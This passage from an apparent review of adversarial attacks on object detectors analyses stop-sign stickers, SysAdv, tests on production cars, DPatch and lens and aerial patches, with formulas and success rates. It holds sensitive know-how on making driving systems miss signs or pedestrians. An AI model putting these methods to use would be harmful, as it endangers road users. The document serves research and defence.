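Few attackers would know exactly which detector a car uses, so it matters whether an attack transfers to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of each ShapeShifter sign through seven other detectors. The table shows the number of photographs in which each model still found a stop sign, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

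| Detector | "Person" | "Sports ball" | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (attacked) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

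Six of the seven other models found the untargeted sign in all 15 photographs, which supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the attack doesn't transfer. But three of the models missed the "person" sign in at least 11 photographs, so the conclusion is too broad for that sign. One of those three was an SSD model, while three other versions of Faster R-CNN nearly always found it.

Eykholt's poster seems to transfer much better, since it fooled Faster R-CNN in 40.2% of outdoor frames. Part of the gap probably comes from how the two groups counted detections. Eykholt and colleagues used a version of Faster R-CNN that reports only detections with a confidence of at least 80%, while Chen and colleagues counted any stop sign above 30%. If the detector had given the sign a confidence of 60%, the first group would have recorded a successful attack and the second a failed one. The 40.2% may also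 include frames in which Faster R-CNN would have missed an unaltered sign.

### Why not just cover the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether anyone would bother with such an attack. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works from every angle and in any light, and defeats every detector. Jalopnik's *Hackers Could Confuse Driverless Cars By Manipulating What They See* had similarly suggested in 2017 that a black marker and some poster board might do just as well.

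Gilmer and colleagues add that signs blow over in the wind or go missing, and that detectors sometimes overlook normal ones. A car has to cope with this even if nobody attacks it. They also doubt that a detector would be worth having if it resisted tiny perturbations but recognised ordinary signs less well.

The main counterargument is that an altered sign could stay in place longer than a missing one. A missing sign affects human drivers too, so someone is likely to report it. Eykholt and colleagues had designed their first stickers to resemble graffiti, which people often see on road signs and tend to ignore. An attacker could also project a pattern onto the sign and switch it off afterwards.

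This argument is convincing only if the pattern is inconspicuous, and most patterns that fooled detectors were not. Lu's group needed an extreme pattern, and Eykholt's more effective version covered the entire sign. Chen and colleagues expected that people would probably notice their signs but still read them as stop signs. The two stickers are the best candidate for a discreet attack, but outdoors they were less effective than the poster, and they transferred poorly. The bag is clearly the better choice against a detector whose weights the attacker can't obtain.

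The objection is weaker when the attacker wants the detector to see something that isn't there. Chen and colleagues point out that a pattern on a lamp post or a rubbish bin might look like street art to passers-by. A fake stop sign would be simpler to make, but people would also see it as a stop sign. The objection also applies less easily to a printed patch that hides a person, because someone trying to get past a camera and a guard can't hide under a bag without attracting attention.

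## Attacks on traffic signs tested on production cars

Eykholt and colleagues scored their stop-sign stickers by the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign. A car's response also depends on a tracker that links detections across frames, a planner that decides when to brake, and the distance the car needs to stop. Hiding a sign in most frames may therefore not change how the car responds if the detector finds it in the few frames that matter.

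### A simulated car that still stopped

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, combined real signs with a simulated car. They printed full-size stop signs altered with RP2, the method behind Eykholt's stickers, and with two later attacks, SIB and FTE. They filmed each sign at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often the attacked detector found it in each of nine distance ranges.

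A driving simulator then applied these rates. Whenever the sign was in the simulated car's view, the software discarded the detection with the probability measured at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

The car never crossed the stop line, although RP2 had hidden the sign from YOLOv2 in 71.2% of frames on average. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered it in time.

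*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a case of over 70% misdetection with no effect on the vehicle. But RP2 was a weak attack at the distances that mattered. The 71.2% is an average over all nine ranges, including five beyond 20 metres where YOLOv2 couldn't detect an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

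The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. Wang and colleagues also tested FTE against YOLOv5 at 35 mph with two braking rates. The car always stopped when braking at 6 m/s², but at 3.4 m/s² it failed to stop in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system. The stopping distance, $v^2/2a$, is about 20 metres at the higher rate and 36 at the lower. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the sign from further away, where FTE works best.

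### Attacking the distances that matter

The same paper introduces SysAdv, which adapts an existing attack to the car's speed and brakes by changing the simulated views over which the attacker optimises the pattern.

The first change concerns the sign's size in the image. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car moves at a constant speed $v$ and records $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per pixel of apparent width is

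$$\frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}$$

As a car approaches a sign at constant speed, its camera records four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels wide as near 100. Earlier attacks sampled sign sizes uniformly, which gave too much weight to close-up views. SysAdv samples each width $s$ with probability proportional to $1/s^2$.

The second change limits the range of distances. SysAdv excludes views from within the braking distance, where the car can no longer stop in time, and views from so far away that the detector would miss an ordinary sign.

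| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, SysAdv | Runs crossing the line with SysAdv, at 25 / 30 / 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% / – / – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% / 100% / – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% / 80% / 100% |

The original attacks caused no violations in these six cases. With SysAdv, the car crossed the line in 43 of 60 runs (72%), compared with less than 30% for either change alone. The 10% figure comes from a version with an added smoothness term; without that term, there were no violations at that speed. The dashes mark speeds that Wang and colleagues left out because the car didn't always stop for an ordinary sign. This seems inconsistent with their first test, in which they reported no such failures at any speed.

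The average share of missed frames is a poor guide to whether a car can stop in time. When FTE with SysAdv was tested against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the detector found the sign in every frame between 5 and 10 metres and in almost every frame between 10 and 15. But it missed it in nearly all frames between 20 and 35 metres, and by the time it saw the sign the car was too close to stop.

Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt designed to hide a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs even without SysAdv, and in 82% with SysAdv. Their finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to stop signs and hard braking, not to physical attacks in general.

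### Four cars on a car-park roof

These simulations used attacks computed with full access to the detector, which isn't available on a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks transfer to four production cars that recognise signs and display them to the driver. Much of the team had worked on the 2023 study.

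The team tested four of these five cars: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The paper labels them C1 to C4 without saying which is which. The team used RP2, SIB and FTE because all three attacks had already transferred between models in physical tests. They did not try SysAdv because it had not been shown to do so.

The researchers computed each attack separately on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then put the printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park. They checked only the car's display and did not test its braking. An attack succeeded if the display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed-limit sign as the car passed it.

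Each car displayed the unaltered signs in every run. With six versions of the attack and three runs of each, every combination of car and sign had 18 attacked runs:

| Car | Sign | Runs in which the attack hid the sign | Car remembers the sign for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 18 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 of 18 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |
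| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 18 | Yes |

All six successes came from two versions, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, and each worked in all three of its trials. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the papers introducing the attacks had reported for transfer to other models. FTE had previously fooled a commercial car of an undisclosed model, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

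Three runs give only a rough estimate of each success rate. An attack that works on half of all drives has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 unsuccessful combinations might work occasionally. Wang and colleagues kept the number of runs low because changing the signs and circling back took more than two hours per car, and the light would have changed over a longer session.

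They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only four cars, each from a different brand. If Toyota was the untested brand, the other four would account for about 19%.

Wang and colleagues informed all four manufacturers and agreed with them not to identify the cars more precisely. The paper reports no fix or reply from any of them.

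### Signs that the car remembers

To find out why the attacks failed, the team parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds and then took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Even after a minute, C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as if the sign were there, whereas a tracker typically drops a missing object within three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car keeps the sign in memory until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. The cars could not have got the sign from a map, because it was put up temporarily on a car-park roof.

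Memorisation makes a disappearance attack harder because a car that recognises the sign just once, at 40 metres for example, can display it even if the attack works perfectly from then on.

Memory of signs can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks also failed on C1, which had no such memory, and both successful versions worked on C2, which did. The patterns may have transferred badly to three of the detectors and well to one. Wang and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers may tune detection separately for each sign type, which might be why C2 missed the altered stop signs but not the speed-limit signs.

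### Every moment or any moment

Averaging success over frames ignores memorisation, so Wang and colleagues proposed two corrected measures. Suppose a car can recognise an ordinary sign from distance $d$. They divide this distance into $n$ ranges, and $f_i$ is the share of frames in range $i$ in which the attack succeeds. If a car travelling at speed $v$ must see a sign for a time $t$ to memorise it, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so before passing, or $d/(nvt)$ in each range. For a disappearance attack, the corrected success rate is

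$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

and for a creation attack it is

$$\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

SysHA is the probability that an attack succeeds at every chance, and SysAA is the probability that it succeeds at least once. If an attack always works in one range and never in the other, the frame average is 50%, but SysHA is 0% and SysAA is 100%.

Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to printed stop signs at up to 30 metres. They tested each pattern on the detector used to compute it and on six others:

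| Attack | Same detector, frame average | Same detector, SysHA | Other detectors, frame average | Other detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and FTE have a higher SysHA on other detectors than on their own, probably because a few of the six detectors almost always missed the sign, which raises the average.

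The measure depends heavily on the memorisation time. For SIB on its own detector at 30 mph, the formula gives 70% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, 50% if it needs half a second and 0.1% if it needs a twentieth of a second. The published values are averages over this range of memorisation times and three speeds. The parked-car test showed only that one second is enough for the car to memorise a sign.

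SysHA also counts some dangerous failures as safe. RP2 was weakest between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10% of frames, which lowers its score considerably. But a car travelling at 30 mph can't stop in time if it first detects a stop sign from 10 metres away. That would be a violation in the 2023 simulation but a failed attack by the display standard.

Hiding a sign is hardest when the car memorises it after detecting it in a single frame. Suppose the sign is visible for 30 frames and an attack hides it with a probability of 95% in each. If the frames were independent, the attack would succeed on $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%, of drives. It would need a probability of 99.8% per frame to succeed on 95% of drives. A creation attack that works in only 5% of frames would succeed on 79% of drives, because the car has to detect the fake sign only once.

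Real frames are not independent. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames, so the sign's size, angle and lighting barely change, and a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. If the 30 frames formed three independent blocks of ten, with identical results within each block, the attack would succeed on $0.95^3$, or 86%, of drives.

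Dependence can also make the attack fail on every drive, if the 5% of frames in which the car detects the sign always occur at the same distance, perhaps because the pattern fails at one particular size. An average of 95% is therefore compatible with almost any result over a whole drive, so researchers need to know where the failures occur.

The number of frames in which the car must detect the sign matters just as much. In *AdROD* (2026), a defence paper that tests SysAdv patches in simulation, the car requires three frames to filter out brief false detections. If an attack failed independently in 5% of frames, requiring three detections in a row instead of one would raise its success rate from 21% to 99.7% of drives.

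The 2023 simulation has a related weakness because it discarded detections independently within each range. Its tracker dropped a sign only after several misses in a row, which independent errors rarely produce. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how effective the original attacks were.

### Fake signs

Wang and colleagues concluded that, on cars that memorise signs, creating a sign is easier than hiding one. Against SIB's own detector, its disappearance attack works in about three times as many frames as its creation attack, but the creation attack scores higher on the corrected measures, at 87.6% to 45.1%.

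The tests on the four cars did not include fake signs. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system on the road. Newer evidence comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that detectors recognise as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van.

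DiffSign succeeded in 97% of runs on production cars from two brands, using two types of sign and ten runs per scenario. The team cleared the car's memory between runs. This result fits the prediction about memorisation, but DiffSign is also a stronger attack on detectors that have no memory. In physical tests over a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions, it succeeded 83.3% of the time, nearly five times as often as SIB.

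The car tests showed that the cars recognised the fake signs, but not whether they would brake for them. Ma and colleagues studied braking in a simulator, where DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run and the earlier attacks caused none.

In the team's user study, 68% of participants mistook pictures from an earlier image-generator method for real traffic signs, so these pictures are little different from ordinary counterfeit signs.

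### Patches against driving detectors since 2025

Several recent papers present patches as attacks on autonomous driving, but many test only a detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch using both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Their method, AdvAD, lowered the average mAP of three detectors on COCO to 28.3, compared with 32.1 for the best earlier patch and 54.2 for a plain grey square. They did not use the third detector, SSD, to compute the patch, and its mAP fell to 32.1, compared with 37.5 for the earlier patch.

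AdvAD's main novelty is a rule that adjusts each detector's weight during optimisation. Removing it raised the scores by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, too little to show that it helps. The team also put patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and ran still images from it through the detectors. They also photographed printed patches and claim high success rates, but publish only example pictures. None of the tests involved a real or simulated vehicle responding to a patch.

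*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests patches along the edge of a traffic sign, again on recognition models. In photographs of altered signs printed on A4 paper, the attack worked less often at greater distances.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested a complete driving agent, TCP, in the CARLA simulator. A patch on the simulated road made the agent stop in all three trials, but only when the patch was adjusted to the simulator's lighting.

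*RACF* (2026) moved from simulation to closed-loop trials with a real vehicle and a stop sign. It overlaid the patch on the detected sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds during braking. Someone using a printed sticker wouldn't have that control over timing. Success depended mostly on how much of the sign the patch covered, so obstruction alone may explain much of the effect.

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that mAP exaggerates the danger patch attacks pose to pedestrians. If a patch splits one good box into several small ones, mAP can drop to almost zero, but a car would presumably still brake for a box around someone's upper body. They tried to make the test more relevant to driving with a measure called PASR, which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them.

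Their attack, P3A, uses this idea in its loss. For each image, it takes the ten boxes with the highest person scores, multiplies each score by the box's IoU with the largest person, and minimises the highest product. It also pads some training images with empty borders so that people take up less of the frame, as they do in pictures taken from a car.

A P3A patch computed on YOLOv2 had a PASR of 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 26% for T-SEA, which P3A builds on. But a patch of random noise scored 23%. PASR counts an image as a success if even one person in it goes undetected, and a detector can easily miss a small or distant person when any patch covers part of them.

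Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at a laboratory of the carmaker Changan, also used a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h to film a person with a printed patch on their chest. They analysed the video with the same detectors, not the car's own system. YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with at most 12 frames with the earlier patches.

The long gap began when the car was less than 4 metres away. Cao and colleagues focused on close range because they consider misses at longer distances unlikely to be dangerous. The 2023 simulation suggests that these longer-range misses are likely to be dangerous at normal speeds. At 50 km/h, stopping takes about 16 metres even with hard braking at 6 m/s², so a car whose detector first misses a pedestrian at 4 metres should already have been braking.

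## Patches that do not touch the object: DPatch and its successors

In most of the physical attacks so far, the pattern sits on the object the attacker wants to hide. A patch can also work from elsewhere in the image, so an attacker might use one poster to hide every car and pedestrian in view without touching any of them.

### How a corner can affect the whole image

Each output of a detector depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, each grid position is computed from the same position in the previous layer and its eight neighbours. Two such layers extend this to 5 × 5 positions, and six extend it to 13 × 13. YOLOv2 shrinks a 416 × 416 pixel image to a 13 × 13 grid, so six of these layers on that grid are enough for the central cell to depend on the whole image. Using the surrounding image usually improves accuracy, since a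 large white shape on water is more likely to be a boat than the same shape on a road. But it also lets a pattern in the corner influence a box in the centre.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, measured this influence. They put a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, less than 6% of the image, in the top left corner and tried to make YOLOv2 miss one chosen class. They used only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. The altered image is

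$$x'=x\odot(1-m)+z\odot m$$

where $z$ is the pattern, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attack adjusts $z$ to lower the class probability in every grid cell that contains an object of the chosen class. It doesn't target objectness.

Saha and colleagues computed one patch per class on half of the PASCAL VOC test images and tested the patches on the other half, where mAP fell from 76.85 to 56.24. Patches tailored to single images lowered mAP by about as much, while a white patch and random noise did not lower it. Before computing these scores, they removed all false detections that overlapped the patch. Otherwise, a patch could sharply lower mAP by causing false detections in its corner, even if the detector still found all the real objects.

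The effect varied greatly between classes. Average precision fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 75.41 to 65.20 for people, but only from 77.39 to 77.12 for dining tables. The detector may rely heavily on surroundings to recognise aeroplanes, which usually appear against sky or a runway. This can't fully explain the difference, because dining tables also appear in predictable places.

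The best evidence that receptive fields matter comes from a modified YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters in its later layers, so those layers do not combine information from neighbouring grid positions. A patch computed for this model had no effect, with an mAP of 59.57 compared with 59.55 on clean images. But the modification lowers accuracy so much that the model's mAP is only three points higher than that of the ordinary YOLOv2 under attack.

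Saha and colleagues therefore tried a milder restriction. During training, they computed how strongly each position $(i,j)$ of an intermediate layer affects the score of a detected box $B$, scaled these gradients $\hat\beta_{ij}$ to add up to 1, and added a loss that rewards influence from inside the box:

$$L=-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

The retrained detector scored 76.09 on clean images and 64.84 against patches computed specifically for it. Retraining preserved nearly all of its accuracy on clean images but removed less than half of the damage caused by the patches.

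### A patch that becomes the only object

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, had earlier tried to blind detectors to every class at once. Where the Robust Adversarial Perturbation attack lowers the scores of proposals on real objects, DPatch tries to make its own patch the only region that the detector treats as an object. The default size is 40 × 40 pixels. The two objectives are

$$P_u=\arg\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,\hat y,\hat B)\big]$$

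$$P_t=\arg\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\,y_t,B_t)\big]$$

where $A(x,s,P)$ is image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted at position $s$, and $L$ is the detector's training loss. The untargeted patch $P_u$ maximises the loss on the true labels $\hat y$ and boxes $\hat B$. The targeted patch $P_t$ minimises the loss on a false list with a single entry, which gives the patch's own box $B_t$ and a chosen label $y_t$ such as "TV".

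Liu and colleagues' training procedure doesn't quite match the first formula. It uses the false list for both the targeted and untargeted versions, and sets the label to 0 in the untargeted one. In practice, both versions therefore train the detector's output towards the patch.

The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone and for YOLO:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
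|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Computed on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted, computed on COCO images | 28.00 | 24.34 |

The 0.98 comes from a patch of only 20 × 20 pixels with the label "TV". For the untargeted attack on Faster R-CNN, Liu and colleagues report an mAP of 0 in their text but 2.90 in their tables. The tables are right, because the scores for the 20 classes average 2.90. For YOLO, they report 0 in both the text and the tables, but the class scores average 3.4.

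These numbers probably do reflect objects that the detector missed. A false "TV" box can lower precision only for the TV class, yet the scores for nearly all other classes also fell almost to zero.

The patch's label mattered more than its size. After the same 200,000 training iterations, a patch labelled "cow" reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 0.38, but one labelled "bicycle" left it at about 25 and one labelled "boat" at 33.50. Enlarging the "cow" patch from 20 × 20 to 80 × 80 pixels lowered the mAP only from 0.38 to 0.29.

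To explain the effect, Liu and colleagues counted where the candidate boxes fell. On clean images the boxes were spread over the whole picture, but with a patch in the top left corner they gathered there. In Faster R-CNN, boxes on the patch could be crowding out boxes on real objects, because only a few hundred of the highest-scoring proposals reach the classifier. YOLO has no such limit, and NMS won't remove the box on a pedestrian in the centre, because a box in the corner doesn't overlap it. In YOLO, the patch therefore has to lower the pedestrian's own score, which it can do only if it lies within the receptive field of that prediction.

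DPatch transfers surprisingly well between detectors. A patch computed on Faster R-CNN degraded YOLO's performance more than one computed on YOLO itself, whereas Dense Adversary Generation lost nearly all of its effect when the backbone changed. Liu and colleagues took DPatch's transfer as proof that the attack works without any knowledge of the model.

### Valid colours and a different loss

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which never limited the patch's pixels to the valid colour range. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel could be 5 or −3, which no image file, screen or printer can reproduce. This may also explain why the patch transferred well, since such extreme inputs could disrupt almost any network, but nobody has tested that.

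Their own attack drops the false list. It takes the true objects $y$ and changes the patch $\delta$ to make the detector's ordinary training loss $J$ as large as possible:

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta J(h_\theta(A(\delta,x,t)),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

This is the projected gradient update with a plus sign, because the attacker wants a higher loss. The clip function keeps the colours valid. As in EOT, each step uses a new image $x$ and a random transformation $t$, which can place the patch anywhere in the image, scales it to between 80 and 120 pixels, rotates it slightly and multiplies its brightness by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6.

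Lee and Kolter compared this with a version of DPatch that they also clipped. The table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 on COCO at three confidence thresholds:

| Threshold | No patch | Clipped DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

Clipping removes most of DPatch's effect. Lee and Kolter describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally better than a random image. Without clipping, DPatch lowered the score to 9.21 at the lowest threshold and Lee and Kolter's attack lowered it to 0.25, though DPatch's patch was always in the top left corner.

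Lee and Kolter suspect that the false list of objects is the cause. Its only object sits on the patch, so in YOLO a single grid cell is responsible for it, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, the loss is low. Boxes on real objects then add a small penalty for objectness and none for position or class, because the false list has no objects there to compare them with. Training can therefore reach a low loss while the detector still reports every car and person. They saw this happen: the detector reported the patch with high confidence alongside everything else. In their own loss, every cell with a real object contributes, and the loss is highest when the detector misses every object.

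This explanation is plausible but was not tested separately. TOG's vanishing attack suggests a direct remedy, since its empty target list penalises the objectness of every candidate box.

The patch may have caused some of the drop to 13.8 without making the detector miss objects elsewhere in the image. It was placed at random, so it sometimes covered an object, and at 120 × 120 pixels it took up 8% of the image. Lee and Kolter also noticed zebra stripes in the optimised pattern, and zebras had the lowest score of any class. False zebra detections on the patch would lower that score even if the detector still found the real zebras.

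The physical test used a patch printed on ordinary paper and held in front of a webcam connected to YOLOv3. The published frames show the detector missing people and objects away from the patch, including moving ones, as long as the patch stayed still. The paper gives no success rate. The patch had less influence on distant objects, and it had to be enlarged when it was at the side of the picture. Even then, it failed to suppress the most confident detections.

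### How large the patch has to be and where it can go

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, repeated this kind of attack with a better control. They minimised objectness scores directly and compared each attacked image with the same image carrying a plain white patch in the same place. If YOLOv3 detects five objects with the white patch and one with the adversarial patch, the attack success rate (ASR) for that image is 80%. Objects that the patch merely covers don't count as successes, and false boxes lower the rate.

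On eight test images, patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels had an attack success rate below 50%, while 100 × 100 patches had one above 90%. Small patches with valid colours are evidently much weaker than DPatch's 20 × 20 results suggest.

A patch trained only at the centre of the image had an attack success rate of 95% there. Moving it by as little as one pixel reduced this to about 18%. Placing the patch at random during training raised the average over positions to 72.1%, and giving each image in a training batch its own position raised it to 73.5%. The last gain is too small to mean much, because runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 3.75 points.

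Liu and colleagues had called DPatch independent of location because a "bicycle" patch trained at random positions did as well as one kept in the same corner. They don't report moving the corner-trained patch after training, the condition under which Pavlitskaya and colleagues found the weakness.

The required size also limits physical use. A patch 100 pixels wide takes up 24% of the width of a 416-pixel image. A camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view sees a scene about 1.15 metres wide at a distance of 1 metre, so the patch must be 28 centimetres wide, roughly the length of a sheet of printer paper. At 10 metres it must be 2.8 metres wide. This is consistent with the success of the webcam test, but an attack at driving distances would need a patch closer to the size of a billboard.

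Pavlitskaya and colleagues also printed their patches. Those trained with changes of position alone hid no objects. They report an ASR of 56.1% after adding random changes in colour, brightness, rotation and size to the training, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this figure comes from photographs or from edited COCO images.

### A sticker on the lens

A pattern on the camera itself avoids the problem of distance, because it takes up the same part of every picture. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, printed faint coloured ovals on transparent film and stuck it to a lens. They wanted YOLOv5 to miss stop signs but still find everything else. The attack simulates the film by mixing each pixel of the scene, $x_{ij}$, with the film's colour $\gamma_{ij}$:

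$$x'_{ij}=(1-\alpha_{ij})\,x_{ij}+\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_{ij}$$

The opacity $\alpha$ is at most 0.4 at the centre of an oval and decreases towards its edge. At an opacity of 0.4, a pixel value of 100 under a colour value of 250 becomes 160. The optimisation adjusts the position, size, slant and colour of eight ovals. Its loss gives a weight of 0.74 to the stop-sign score, 0.15 to the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, 0.10 to changes in the scores of other classes and 0.01 to colours that a printer can't reproduce.

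In edited images, the average precision for stop signs fell from 95.17 to 52.70. For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues put the film on a webcam and pointed it at a computer screen showing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that YOLOv5 missed:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
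| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals hid a fifth of the stop signs, so the optimisation accounts for about 22 percentage points of the 42.27%. It raised the share of other objects missed by only two points, which is more impressive. The plain films hid more stop signs but nearly blinded the camera. Someone with access to the lens could do that with tape, and the driver or the car's software would be more likely to notice it than the optimised patch.

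Zolfi and colleagues present the 42.27% of signs missed as almost identical to the 42.47-point fall in average precision on edited images. The two figures measure different things, so their agreement is a coincidence. The researchers also observe, more relevantly for driving, that in most scenes the detector found the sign only late, when a car might no longer have time to stop.

They also tried films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film made the car miss a stop sign, and a cyan one made it display a red traffic light as green. These films were plain colours without the optimised ovals, so the test shows only that discolouring the picture can mislead a production car.

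The lens sticker is also a less clear example than DPatch of an attack that does not touch the object. It never touches the physical stop sign, but its ovals can overlap the sign in the image.

### Patches seen from above

Aerial cameras film small objects from far away, often with a lot of empty ground around them. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested Lee and Kolter's attack under these conditions. They attached a patch 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route and filmed the Jeep with a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They ran the footage through four versions of Faster R-CNN and found no frame in which a patch worked.

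The patches did work when pasted into images, including frames from the desert, and some produced false detections in close-up phone photographs of the prints. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the change of scale was the main problem. In one digital test, resizing either the patch or the image to 89.5% cancelled the attack.

The mismatch in their physical test was far greater. One patch was 160 pixels wide and computed on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so it corresponded to an object 48 metres across. The printed version was 40 times smaller. They used EOT to optimise only one patch, and even then only for sizes between half and double the original. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of what a patch designed for the right scale could do, but it does show how easily the attack fails when the attacker can't predict how large the patch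 will appear.

Their digital results also support Saha and colleagues' warning about mAP. On drone photographs of a military vehicle, the larger of two patches reduced the detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still put a box on most of the vehicles, but false boxes on the patch had higher scores. Some of the correct boxes may have scored too low to pass a normal threshold, so the patch may still have hidden some vehicles in practice. On aerial photographs of cars, by contrast, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01. An unoptimised patch of the same size reduced it to 0.38, presumably by covering cars.

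Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had already succeeded with patches of a similar size. They printed one 1.19 by 0.84 metre pattern for a car's roof and another as three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, to lay on the ground around the car. The attack minimises the highest objectness score in the image, with the same penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes that Eykholt and colleagues used for stop signs.

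This test probably worked because Du and colleagues scaled the patch in the training images to roughly the size it would have when printed, and took those images in the same street and car park where they later ran the attack. They filmed the street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and the car park from a drone at 60 metres.

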